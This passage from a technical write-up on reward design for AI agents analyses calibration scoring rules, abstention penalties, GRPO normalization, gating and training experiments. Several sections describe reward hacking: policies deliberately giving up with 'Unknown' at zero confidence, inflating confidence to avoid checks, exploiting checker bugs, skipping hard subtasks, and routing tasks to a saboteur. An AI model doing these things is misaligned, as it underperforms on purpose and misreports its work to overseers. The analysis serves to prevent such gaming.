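A designer can also make log loss safe by setting a minimum for the stated confidence. Tan and colleagues calculate that a weight of about 0.19 is safe when the policy can't state a confidence below 1/203 (roughly 0.5%). Limiting confidence to a fixed list of values, such as whole percentages, does little harm to honesty because the best available report is always one of the two values nearest the true probability.

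### Penalties for wrong answers and thresholds for answering

If a subtask is risky and the agent will probably get it wrong, "I don't know" may be the most useful response. The reward with k = 2 encourages this response when the agent's chance of being right is below 50%, but it doesn't distinguish an honest "I don't know" from sabotage. Adding a separate option to abstain lets the designer tell them apart.

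Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, consider a test that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. Answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L. This is positive when p is above L/(1 + L). If the designer wants the policy to answer only when p is at least some threshold t, solving t = L/(1 + L) gives the penalty

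L = t/(1 − t).

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a threshold of 75% requires 3, and a threshold of 90% requires 9. In the worked example about checking, the agent should accept a partner's result unchecked only if it is at least 93% likely to be right. Training the agent to vouch for results only when it is that confident would require a penalty of about 13. Giving t points for abstaining, where t is the threshold, and none for errors creates the same incentive, since it only shifts and rescales the scores.

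Most benchmarks set L, the penalty for a wrong answer, to zero, so a guess can never score worse than an abstention. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got over three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty in the question, since the harm from an error differs from one task to another. This helps only to the extent that a model can judge how likely it is to be right. When they tested four frontier models from 2025, the models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

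A single threshold t rewards the policy only for placing its confidence on the correct side of t. If t is 75%, the reward treats answers at 76% and 99% confidence the same. To reward accurate confidence across the full range, the training code can use many thresholds at once. The policy outputs its confidence q, and for each t the code counts the answer as given if q is at least t and as an abstention otherwise. If w(t) is the weight on threshold t, a right answer earns the integral of w(t) from 0 to q, and a wrong one loses the integral of w(t)t/(1 − t) over the same range.

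Stating q = p is optimal because the policy then answers at every threshold where answering has a positive expected score and abstains at all others. Being more likely to be right can't lower the expected score at any threshold, so the reward gives the policy no incentive to fail on purpose.

The weights w(t) = 2(1 − t) give a reward of 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. Since 2q − q² equals 1 − (1 − q)², this is the reward used by Damani and colleagues, correctness minus the Brier penalty. That reward is therefore an average of abstention tests, with more weight on lenient thresholds than on strict ones. Tan and colleagues prove that every safe reward has this form for some choice of weights, plus a fixed amount for right answers and a fixed amount for wrong ones. The first amount must be at least as large as the second.

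The designer can use this to fit the reward to the job. Misstating the confidence lowers the expected reward only at thresholds between p and q. In the worked example about checking, the agent's best choice changes only at 44% and 93%, which is why the Brier penalty could punish a harmless misstatement more than a harmful one. Putting most of the weight near those two values would correct this. But confidence between the two thresholds would then get little training, so the designer needs to know what other decisions people will base on it.

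### Leaning toward over- or underconfidence

All safe rewards that strictly favor truthful reports have the same best report, but they differ in how much misreporting confidence lowers the expected reward. With the Brier penalty, overstating confidence by 20 points lowers it as much as understating by 20.

Equal weights on all thresholds, w(t) = 1, give a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If the true probability is 70%, stating 90% loses about 0.130 compared with stating 70%, while stating 50% loses only about 0.047. The reward penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence because errors at strict thresholds carry very large penalties. Tan and colleagues also construct rewards that penalize underconfidence more, including one where stating 90% loses about 0.018 and stating 50% loses about 0.024.

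They suggest that a model unsure of its own probability will err toward the side with the smaller penalty, but this uncertainty alone is no reason to lean. If a policy assigns equal odds to 60% and 80% being the true probability, its best report under any proper rule is still 70%, because the expected reward is linear in the true probability. Leaning slightly toward the side with the smaller penalty raises the expected reward when the report itself is inaccurate, for instance when the number the model writes scatters around its target. Real training produces plenty of such inaccuracy, and the models that Tan and colleagues trained mostly did shift in the expected direction.

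For an agent that vouches for partners' work, a reward that leans toward underconfidence makes sense if accepting an error is much worse than running an unnecessary check. But it is a weak tool, because it doesn't change what a perfectly trained policy would report, and the designer can build that difference directly into the rule that decides when to check.

### What the theorems assume

In these proofs, p is the probability that an answer is correct given the information and computing power available to the policy. Damani and colleagues note that an answer is either right or wrong once it exists, but a predictor can still be uncertain about it when either resource is limited. The theorem shows that the reward favors reporting this uncertainty honestly, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy has looked at the evidence it needs.

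The proofs also assume that the training code grades answers correctly. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones, the best confidence to report for an answer with a 30% chance of being right is 35.5%, the probability that the checker accepts it. Random mistakes like these cause only small distortions. A consistent bug in the checker is much worse, because both parts of the theorem then apply to passing the check rather than to being right. The policy does best by choosing the answer that exploits the bug and stating high confidence in it. The proofs don't cover partly right answers, which are common in software projects.

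The theorems concern expected reward, but standard GRPO maximizes a different quantity because it divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. Both Damani et al. and Tan et al. left out this division in their experiments.

The assumption that fits delegation worst is that the policy receives a question, answers it and states its confidence, all in one step. In a delegated job, the confidence it states can change what happens next. Suppose any confidence below 93% triggers a check, and each check lowers the reward by 0.01. If a result is 85% likely to be right, stating 93% lowers the policy's expected Brier reward by only 0.0064, so the policy gains by exaggerating unless the errors it lets through reduce the rest of its reward enough.

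The policy also chooses a partner before it reports its confidence. Suppose one partner is right 60% of the time, but the policy can't tell its good results from its bad ones. Another is right only 50% of the time, but its failures are obvious. With correctness minus the Brier penalty as the reward, the policy earns an average of 0.36 per result from the more accurate partner and 0.50 from the less accurate one, because it can correctly report 0% or 100% confidence in each of the latter's results. The theorem shows that the policy should give the answer most likely to be right once it has the information, but not that it should pick the partner most likely to be right. If someone can easily redo the obvious failures, the less accurate partner may be the better choice, but the reward favors that partner even if nobody can.

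A calibration component averaged on its own rewards delegating to a partner that always fails as much as delegating to one that always succeeds. If the agent reports its confidence honestly, its expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p), where p is the partner's chance of success, and this is zero in both cases. SENTINEL's saboteur is almost certain to fail at high stakes, so a policy that had identified it could give it those tasks, state zero confidence and get a nearly perfect Brier score. Only the completion component would discourage this.

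### When the policy chooses its own questions

Both papers on these rewards use a fixed set of questions, but an orchestrator can skip subtasks and may also decide which claims to attach a confidence to. Suppose ten subtasks have a 90% chance of success and ten have a 50% chance. If the reward is correctness minus the Brier penalty, an honest policy that attempts all twenty earns an average of 0.53. If the average covers only attempted subtasks, the policy can raise its score to 0.81 by skipping the ten harder ones.

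Adding up the scores instead of averaging them creates the opposite problem. An honest claim has an expected reward of p², which is never negative, so every extra claim helps. The policy can fill its report with statements that are certain to be true, such as that a file exists, and collect a full point for each while keeping every stated confidence perfectly calibrated.

The designer can prevent both by fixing the list in advance. The training code would require one confidence per subtask on the original list and count a skipped subtask as a wrong answer at zero confidence. Skipping then earns 0 and an honest attempt earns p² on average, where p is the chance of success, so attempting is never worse. But the advantage is small for hard subtasks. At a 10% chance of success, an attempt is worth only 0.01, against 0.10 with a reward for correctness alone. Any efficiency penalty above 0.01 for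 making the attempt would again favor skipping. Halving the weight on the Brier penalty raises the value of the attempt to 0.055 but weakens the incentive to state the confidence accurately.

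## What weights can and cannot do

Changing a weight, such as the one on the Brier penalty, changes how large a gain in one component must be to offset a loss in another. But some compromises between components can't be reached with any choice of weights, and the training method can also change a weight's effect.

### Compromises that a weighted sum misses

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward component and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front. If all weights are positive, the policy with the highest weighted sum is on the front, since any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum.

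It can still miss good policies on the front. Suppose there are three ways to handle the refactoring job:

| Policy | Completion | Error detection | Sum with equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Strict | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Balanced | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

None of the three policies dominates another, but no weights make the balanced policy the best. With weight w on completion and 1 − w on detection, the fast policy scores 0.2 + 0.8w and the strict one 1 − 0.8w. The higher of these is never below 0.60, while the balanced policy always scores 0.55. Moving w from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the best policy from strict to fast. If the balanced policy scored 0.65 on both components, it would be best only for w between about 0.44 and 0.56.

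On a graph of completion against detection, the balanced policy lies below the straight line joining two other policies. No choice of positive weights can make it the best option, because at least one of those two policies always has a higher weighted sum. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues described this limit in *On the Limitations of Scalarisation for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning of Pareto Fronts* (2008).

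Whether this matters depends on what the designer averages. An agent that flips a coin before each job to choose between the fast and strict policies averages 0.60 on both components, more than the balanced policy gets on either. But it lets 80% of the errors through on half its jobs and leaves 80% of the subtasks undone on the other half. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between valuing the average result and averaging the value of each result. If a job is only as good as its weaker score, the coin-flipping agent scores 0.60 by the first method and 0.20 by the second, while the balanced policy scores 0.55 by both. Someone with a single software project should care about the second method. Since the training code scores each run separately, a designer can apply that method by rewarding the lower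 of the two scores instead of their sum.

### When two rewards disagree

A designer who does want a weighted sum may still choose the wrong weights. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal test for whether a proxy reward can mislead. Write J₁(π) for the expected reward of policy π under one reward and J₂(π) for its expected reward under another. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

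J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom looks safe because it never ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order to the true reward.

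That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic, and does so 60% of the time, earns 0.6 under both the proxy and the true reward. One that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic half the time, earns 0.5 under the proxy but 1.5 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if all randomized policies are available, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant.

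The simplest version of the proof uses mixtures of two policies. Suppose two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders, and neither reward is constant. Then some policy is best under both rewards, and some policy is worst under both. A mixture follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the expected reward rises from its minimum to its maximum under both rewards. Any other policy π therefore ties with one mixture under the first reward and with one under the second. If those mixtures were different, one halfway between them would beat π under one reward and lose to it under the other. They must therefore be the same mixture for every π, so the two rewards rank all policies identically.

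The theorem still applies when the comparison includes only policies that score nearly as well as possible. So if a designer's true weights are 0.35 on completion and 0.30 on detection, a training reward with weights of 0.34 and 0.31 is hackable whenever the two components conflict.

This makes the definition a poor guide to how much harm to expect. If every component lies between 0 and 1, the best policy under the wrong weights falls short of the true optimum by at most the sum of the errors in the weights, which here is 0.02. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict and suggest ignoring disagreements smaller than a chosen amount. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under an existing base policy, and counts it as hackable if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true reward than the base policy. Under this definition,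 slightly wrong weights usually wouldn't make a proxy hackable. Larger losses must have another cause, such as a component that measures the wrong thing or a training method that doesn't find the policy with the highest score.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Some extra rewards can't change the ranking of policies at all. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which ones. Let Φ(s) be a number attached to each state s of the job, such as 0.05 for every subtask that currently passes its tests. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the shaping reward

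F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. Over a whole run, each state's Φ enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these cancel. Only the first and last states remain. If Φ is zero at the end of every run, the total is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This is the same for every policy, so the ranking stays the same.

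With γ = 1, an agent gains 0.05 when a subtask starts passing its tests and loses 0.05 if it breaks again, so it can't gain reward by repeatedly breaking and repairing the same code. A flat bonus for each repair would reward that behavior. Skalse and colleagues mention a similar failure in a boat-racing game, where the boat spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, conversely, any shaping reward based on state changes that isn't potential-based makes a worse policy optimal in some environment.

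Under GRPO with one total score per run, this kind of shaping has no effect. All runs in a group start from the same prompt, so shaping shifts every total by the same constant, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's mean. Shaping can speed up learning only if the training code assigns credit to individual steps.

The theorem also doesn't cover most auxiliary rewards in a composite. A designer adds an efficiency reward, for example, to change which policy is best, because the best policy for completion alone takes too many steps.

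### Why training can settle on the easier component

Auxiliary rewards are often easier to earn than the primary one. Any model can write a short answer, for example, but writing a correct one takes skill. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studies how GRPO behaves under this imbalance in a setting with two binary reward components, called channels. For a single prompt, the policy chooses among three actions: one that earns nothing, one that favors the auxiliary reward and one that favors the primary reward.

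Two parameters describe the task. Compatibility, η, is the chance that a response earns both rewards. Primary success, ρ, is the chance that a response aimed at the primary reward earns that reward, given that it doesn't earn both, so a low ρ means a hard task. The last two columns below use η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9.

| Outcome | Auxiliary action | Primary action | Auxiliary, example | Primary, example |
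| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both rewards | η | η | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Auxiliary only | 1 − η | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Primary only | 0 | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | 0.81 |
| Neither | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) | 0 | 0.09 |

An aggregation rule f is symmetric if swapping the two components leaves the score unchanged, as in an equally weighted sum. Li and colleagues prove that if a symmetric rule scores one success higher than none, and two successes no lower than one, training converges to the auxiliary action whenever η and ρ are both below 1. This holds for any group size of at least two, any step size and any starting policy. The proof replaces each random GRPO update with its average, so it describes the trend and not the noise of a particular run.

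The reason is that the auxiliary action never fails completely. The two actions earn both rewards equally often. The rest of the time, the auxiliary action always has one success and the primary action has one only with probability ρ. Its advantage in expected score is

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)[f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)].

In the example, the two components average 0.55 for the auxiliary action and 0.505 for the primary one. This gap of 0.045 is enough for training to produce an agent that always takes the auxiliary action.

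Suppose the designer's true reward is 0.9 times the primary component plus 0.1 times the auxiliary one. The auxiliary action is then worth 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19, and the primary action is worth 0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.83. Li and colleagues started a simulation with a 45% probability of the primary action and a 5% probability of the auxiliary action. The true reward rose at first, as the policy moved away from the action that earns nothing, so a designer who looked only at early training would have thought the reward was working. The true reward then fell toward 0.19. With groups of eight, the policy reached 99% probability on the auxiliary action after 10,235 GRPO updates.

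Convergence to the easier component is sometimes correct. With true weights w_P on the primary component and w_A on the auxiliary one, the primary action is better by (1 − η)(ρw_P − w_A). With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it is better only if ρ is above about 0.11. On harder tasks, where ρ is lower, the auxiliary action is better under the designer's own weights.

The theorem also does not establish how long convergence takes. In one calculation with η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, it took about a million updates. A real training run might stop long before then, although Li and colleagues saw the same failure within 500 steps when they trained language models.

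### Why a smaller weight may not help

An equally weighted sum does not suit someone who cares nine times as much about the primary component. The obvious remedy is to reduce the auxiliary weight. The primary action has the higher expected reward whenever w_A/w_P is below ρ, so any ratio below 0.9 is enough in the example.

GRPO can undo this correction because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Take a group of eight responses in which none is correct and one is short. If brevity has weight w, the short response scores w and the others score 0. The mean is w/8 and the standard deviation is w√7/8, so the short response's advantage is

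(w − w/8) / (w√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65.

The brevity weight cancels, so the advantage is 2.65 whether that weight is 0.5, 0.1 or 0.001. A correct response in the group would change this. The next table shows the effect on a short wrong answer when the two weights add up to 1.

| Rest of the group | Brevity weight 0.5 | Brevity weight 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven long wrong answers | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| Six long wrong answers and one long correct one | 1.73 | −0.08 |

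The small weight works in the second group, where training slightly discourages the short wrong answer. It fails in the first group. Groups like the first are common on hard prompts. If each of the other seven responses has a 10% chance of being right, all seven are wrong about 48% of the time.

Li and colleagues calculated the highest ratio of auxiliary to primary weight at which GRPO still settles on the primary action, using groups of eight and setting compatibility to zero. A ratio of 1 means that GRPO settles on the primary action whenever the auxiliary weight is smaller than the primary weight.

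| Primary success ρ | Limit from expected reward | GRPO, starting mostly on primary | GRPO, starting mostly on auxiliary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | none found |

On easy tasks, the auxiliary weight can be higher under GRPO than expected reward would imply. But at ρ = 0.3, a policy that starts out mostly choosing the auxiliary action ends up choosing it even when the auxiliary weight is a thousandth of the primary weight. Training sets contain both easy and hard prompts, so Li and colleagues conclude that no single weight is safe for all of them. Their model treats each prompt separately, though. A language model applies what it learns on one prompt to others, so training on easy prompts might prevent this failure on hard ones. In their training experiments on mathematics, weights of 0.9 and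 0.1 preserved accuracy in one of four settings.

Damani et al. and Tan et al. left out the division when they trained models to state their confidence. Without the division, the weight affects the advantage again. In the all-wrong group, the short answer's advantage is 0.44 at a weight of 0.5 and 0.09 at a weight of 0.1. The designer still needs a ratio below ρ, which may be close to zero on the hardest prompts.

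### Normalizing each component separately

Plain GRPO adds the components first and normalizes the total, so the component that varies most has the most influence. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show that for uncorrelated components, the correlation between a component and the advantage equals the component's standard deviation divided by that of the total. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so training almost ignores the first component. Their method normalizes each component within the group and then adds the results:

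A = Σₖ (rₖ − meanₖ) / stdₖ.

Both correlations are then 0.71. Scoring completion from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 also makes no difference, which helps when the components come from different tools with arbitrary scales. But multiplying a component by a weight before this step has no effect either, for the same reason.

GDPO, the method by Liu and colleagues, therefore applies the weights after normalization:

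A = Σₖ wₖ(rₖ − meanₖ) / stdₖ.

GDPO then rescales these sums across the whole batch of prompts. In the all-wrong group, correctness doesn't vary, so it contributes nothing. Before rescaling, the short answer gets 1.32 at a weight of 0.5 and 0.26 at a weight of 0.1. The weight still matters after rescaling unless every group in the batch is like this one. GDPO also distinguishes between beating another run on two components and beating it on only one, which GRPO can't do in a group of two.

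Some information still gets lost. Liu and colleagues give an example with three runs that score 1, 1 and 0 on one component and 0, 0 and 1 on another. All three totals are equal, so GRPO learns nothing from this group. They write that GDPO would learn from it, but that is true only if the components have different weights. The normalized scores on the two components are exact opposites, so with equal weights they add up to zero.

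Normalizing the reward components separately also doesn't determine which one matters more. Li and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO, but in their calculations for η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, MO-GRPO settles on the auxiliary action after 7,186 updates, faster than GRPO does. When ρ = 0.9 and compatibility is above 0.18, MO-GRPO can settle on either action, depending on where it starts.

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces a component's weight as the policy masters it. The method multiplies wₖ by (1 − sₖ)^γ, where sₖ is the average share of the component's possible reward that runs in the current batch earn. The exponent γ sets the strength of the adjustment and is not the discount factor. If runs earn 95% of the available efficiency reward and 40% of the completion reward, then with γ = 1 and equal starting weights, completion gets twelve times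 the weight of efficiency. With γ = 0, the method is the same as GDPO.

This limits the influence of an easy component once the policy has learned it, but the policy can still get worse at it again. The method also assumes that unearned reward can still be earned. If a broken test prevents any run from scoring above 40% on completion, completion keeps its high weight for no benefit.

### Constraints and strict priority

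A designer may find it easier to set a target, such as catching 90% of errors, than a weight. A constrained objective maximizes the primary reward J_P subject to a minimum bₖ for each other component, as in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026). The usual way to train for this uses

J_P(π) + Σₖ μₖ[Jₖ(π) − bₖ],

where each μₖ is an adjustable weight called a Lagrange multiplier. After each update to the policy, the training code also updates the multiplier:

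μₖ ← max{0, μₖ + α(bₖ − Jₖ)}.

The multiplier grows while the component is below its target and shrinks once it is above, at a speed set by α, so the designer no longer has to guess how much weight to give the component relative to the others.

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses constraints to stop a policy from pushing any component of the reward too far. Each component scores a different aspect of language quality and is a good proxy only up to a point, so the method tries to keep each one within its useful range. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), the original version bounds the multipliers on the components between −1 and 1, so a component can count against the policy as well as for it. This would suit error detection, where the last gains in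 score may come mainly from rejecting correct work.

At any moment, though, a constrained objective is still a weighted sum. Suppose the designer requires a detection rate of at least 0.50 in the earlier example with three policies. The balanced policy meets the target, but for any fixed multiplier either the fast or the strict policy has the highest weighted sum, so the agent may switch back and forth between those two as the multiplier changes.

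GRPO's normalization can cancel a multiplier, just as it cancels a weight. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tries to construct the advantage so that a larger multiplier enforces its constraint more strongly.

The multiplier can also adjust too late. Li and colleagues tested a version that required half the responses to be short, with a starting multiplier of 0.5 and α = 0.05. If every response is short, the multiplier falls by 0.025 per update and reaches zero after twenty updates. The policy then trains on correctness alone, but in their experiments it had already switched to bare guesses and did not recover.

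Strict priority, or lexicographic ordering, allows no trade-off between the components. Policy π ranks above π′ if J_P(π) > J_P(π′), or if the two are equal and J_A(π) > J_A(π′), where J_A is the expected auxiliary reward. Exact ties between measured averages are rare, so in practice the designer needs a tolerance. For example, the designer could choose the most efficient policy among those within one percentage point of the best completion rate.

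For single runs, strict priority is equivalent to a weighted sum with a small enough weight on the auxiliary reward. With twenty subtasks, the primary reward R_P, the fraction completed, changes in steps of 0.05. The score R_P + 0.04R_A therefore always ranks a run that completes more subtasks first, as long as the auxiliary reward R_A stays between 0 and 1. But strict priority doesn't fix the problem with hard prompts. When all eight runs fail equally, they tie on the primary reward and differ only on the auxiliary reward, so a single short failure again gets an advantage of 2.65.

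### Gating

Gating avoids this by paying nothing for the auxiliary reward when a run fails. Li and colleagues use the formula

R = R_P(1 + λR_A)/(1 + λ),

where λ > 0 sets the size of the bonus. Here is how it compares with three other rules, with λ = 1:

| Rule | Neither | Auxiliary only | Primary only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
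| Lower of the two | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gating | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Using the lower of the two scores as the reward also gives zero reward for a short wrong answer, but it does the same for a long correct one. In the two-component model, both actions therefore have an average reward of η, so training does not favor the primary one.

Li and colleagues prove, in the same model as their first theorem, that training with gating converges to the primary action from any starting policy and for any λ above zero, if η is below 1 and ρ is above 0. A response that earns only the auxiliary reward gets the lowest possible score, so its advantage is never positive. In the all-wrong group, every score is zero, so the policy doesn't change. In the example with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the gated policy put 99% of its probability on the primary action after 395 updates.

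Liu and colleagues describe an earlier form of gating that gives the auxiliary reward only if the primary reward reaches a threshold. When both rewards are 0 or 1, the two forms differ only by a constant factor, which has no effect in GRPO.

When a job can be partly complete, the gate no longer ensures that a complete run outscores an incomplete one. Under Li and colleagues' formula with λ = 1, a run that completes all twenty subtasks with an efficiency of 0.2 scores 0.60, while one that completes fourteen with an efficiency of 1 scores 0.70. Rewarding efficiency only when all subtasks are complete would prevent this, but if each subtask independently succeeds 95% of the time, only 36% of runs would earn anything for efficiency.

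The guarantee also depends on gating the right component. If no component is clearly the primary one, Li and colleagues suggest training briefly on each component alone and choosing the one that moves the model least from where it started. They reason that an easily exploited reward pushes a model toward behavior it almost never showed before. This method selected correctness in all their experiments. In their three-action model, however, it picks whichever action was more common at the start, so if an agent already tends to accept partners' results unchecked, the method might select efficiency.

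Li and colleagues' method assumes that exactly one component deserves priority, and a delegation reward may not have one. SENTINEL weights detection almost as heavily as completion. If an agent is rewarded for detection only when the job succeeds, one that exposes the saboteur but can't finish the job gets nothing for exposing it. And if the check on completion has a flaw, an agent that exploits it gets the auxiliary rewards as well as the completion reward.

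A combined reward should never score calibration only when the answer is right. If a right answer receives a reward of 1 − (1 − q)², where q is the stated confidence, and a wrong answer receives 0, a policy maximizes its expected reward by always stating 100% confidence, even if it is right only one time in ten.

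## Training experiments on correctness and calibration

Models trained only to be correct tend to claim near-certainty about everything. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. With a reward for correctness alone, the model answered 63.0% of the test questions correctly and had an expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, of 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would have the same ECE. The trained model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

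When the reward was correctness minus the Brier penalty, ECE fell to 0.03 and accuracy was 62.1%. The test had 1,000 questions, so a 0.9-point gap in accuracy is within sampling error. The Brier score was 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.235 the model would have scored by always stating 62.1% confidence, so its confidence only weakly distinguished correct answers from wrong ones.

The training prompt also told the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number. The reward improved calibration more than this analysis did. Asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only to 0.34, while the calibrated model had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis and used fewer than half as many tokens.

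Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave similar results. Accuracy was 72.7% with the Brier penalty and 72.9% with correctness alone, and ECE was 0.10 with the penalty and 0.26 without it. Calibration carried over less well to other kinds of questions. On six datasets that the HotpotQA models had not trained on, ECE was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training on correctness and 0.21 after training with the Brier penalty. Accuracy there was slightly higher with the penalty (56.2% against 53.9%), but for the mathematics models it was slightly lower (50.9% against 52.5%).

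Before reinforcement learning on mathematics, one variant was trained to imitate 500 examples that included a stronger model's analyses of uncertainty. It had the lowest ECE of the mathematics models, but its accuracy on other subjects was only 43.8%. Most of the apparent loss in accuracy came from a formatting habit it learned from training on mathematics. Damani and colleagues read its responses and found that it often reasoned its way to the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt to warn against this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

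### Models that learned to give up

Tan and colleagues tested whether confidence reward hacking, the deliberate errors that their theory predicts, happens in practice. They trained three small models, of which Qwen2.5-3B went through every combination of reward and dataset. Two datasets contain mathematics problems (BigMath and the harder DeepMath). The others are HotpotQA and a modified version that removes two of the source paragraphs at random, so that some questions lack the facts they need. These are the 3B model's accuracies, in percent:

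| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 32.3 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 21.0 | 65.7 |
| Correctness − Brier | 31.2 | 39.8 | 63.2 | 20.3 | 65.0 |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 9.6 | 65.1 |
| Correctness − log loss | 27.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 2.0 | 64.7 |
| Correctness − 0.19 × log loss | 31.4 | 42.6 | 62.7 | 20.9 | 65.4 |
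| Brier only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Rewarding calibration alone destroyed accuracy on every dataset. Doubling the weight on the Brier score also destroyed accuracy on DeepMath, at every level of difficulty, but had almost no effect on BigMath or ordinary HotpotQA. On modified HotpotQA, it reduced correct answers by 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. Where reward hacking occurred, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence.

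In theory, doubling the weight means that giving up earns a higher expected reward than trying when the chance of success is below 50%. That fits the DeepMath results, where even the correctness-only model ended with a success rate between 39% and 53% at each level of difficulty. It doesn't explain the BigMath results, where the model kept trying hard questions despite a success rate of only 32% on them. The model probably learned to keep trying from BigMath's other questions, which are much easier. Learning when to give up is easier in modified HotpotQA because a missing paragraph is a clue in the prompt itself.

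Damani and colleagues also saw accuracy fall to zero when they rewarded calibration alone. When the reward included correctness, they found no clear hacking on real questions, mainly because their usual reward has a Brier weight of 1, which is safe in theory. They also tested one unsafe reward, correctness minus log loss. In a toy task with this reward, the model had to guess the next draw from an unknown five-way lottery, and it soon gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. On HotpotQA, the same reward still produced 59.5% accuracy.

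Damani and colleagues' model was more than twice the size of the 3B model in the table. They trained it on questions with missing paragraphs, but the 59.5% comes from questions with both relevant paragraphs in place, where a model gains least by giving up. This test could have missed a model that gave up only on harder questions, but it would have shown a collapse like that of the 3B model, which fell from 62.7% to 20.2% even on easy questions.

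A safe reward can also reduce accuracy. Tan and colleagues tested the reward that weights all thresholds equally, which in theory cannot favor deliberate errors. On DeepMath's hard questions, it led to 29.2% accuracy, compared with 41.9% when only correctness was rewarded. One possible reason is that it gives very little reward for hard questions. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right receives about 0.05 on average, little more than half of what it receives with the Brier penalty. The theorem establishes which policy scores highest, but not how quickly training finds it.

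### The same reward in other experiments

Other researchers have since used correctness minus the Brier penalty as a baseline, and their results are less favorable to it. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) trained three models on mathematics. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and on programming. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that search Wikipedia before answering. The table compares the original experiment and each rerun with training on correctness alone.

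| Experiment | Model | Test | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, with Brier penalty | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0 | 62.1 | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 72.9 | 72.7 | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 56.9 | 54.8 | 0.40 → 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 66.6 | 66.0 | 0.32 → 0.16 |
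| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B | Mathematics | 59.5 | 52.1 | 0.35 → 0.29 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 57.4 | 56.5 | 0.37 → 0.14 |
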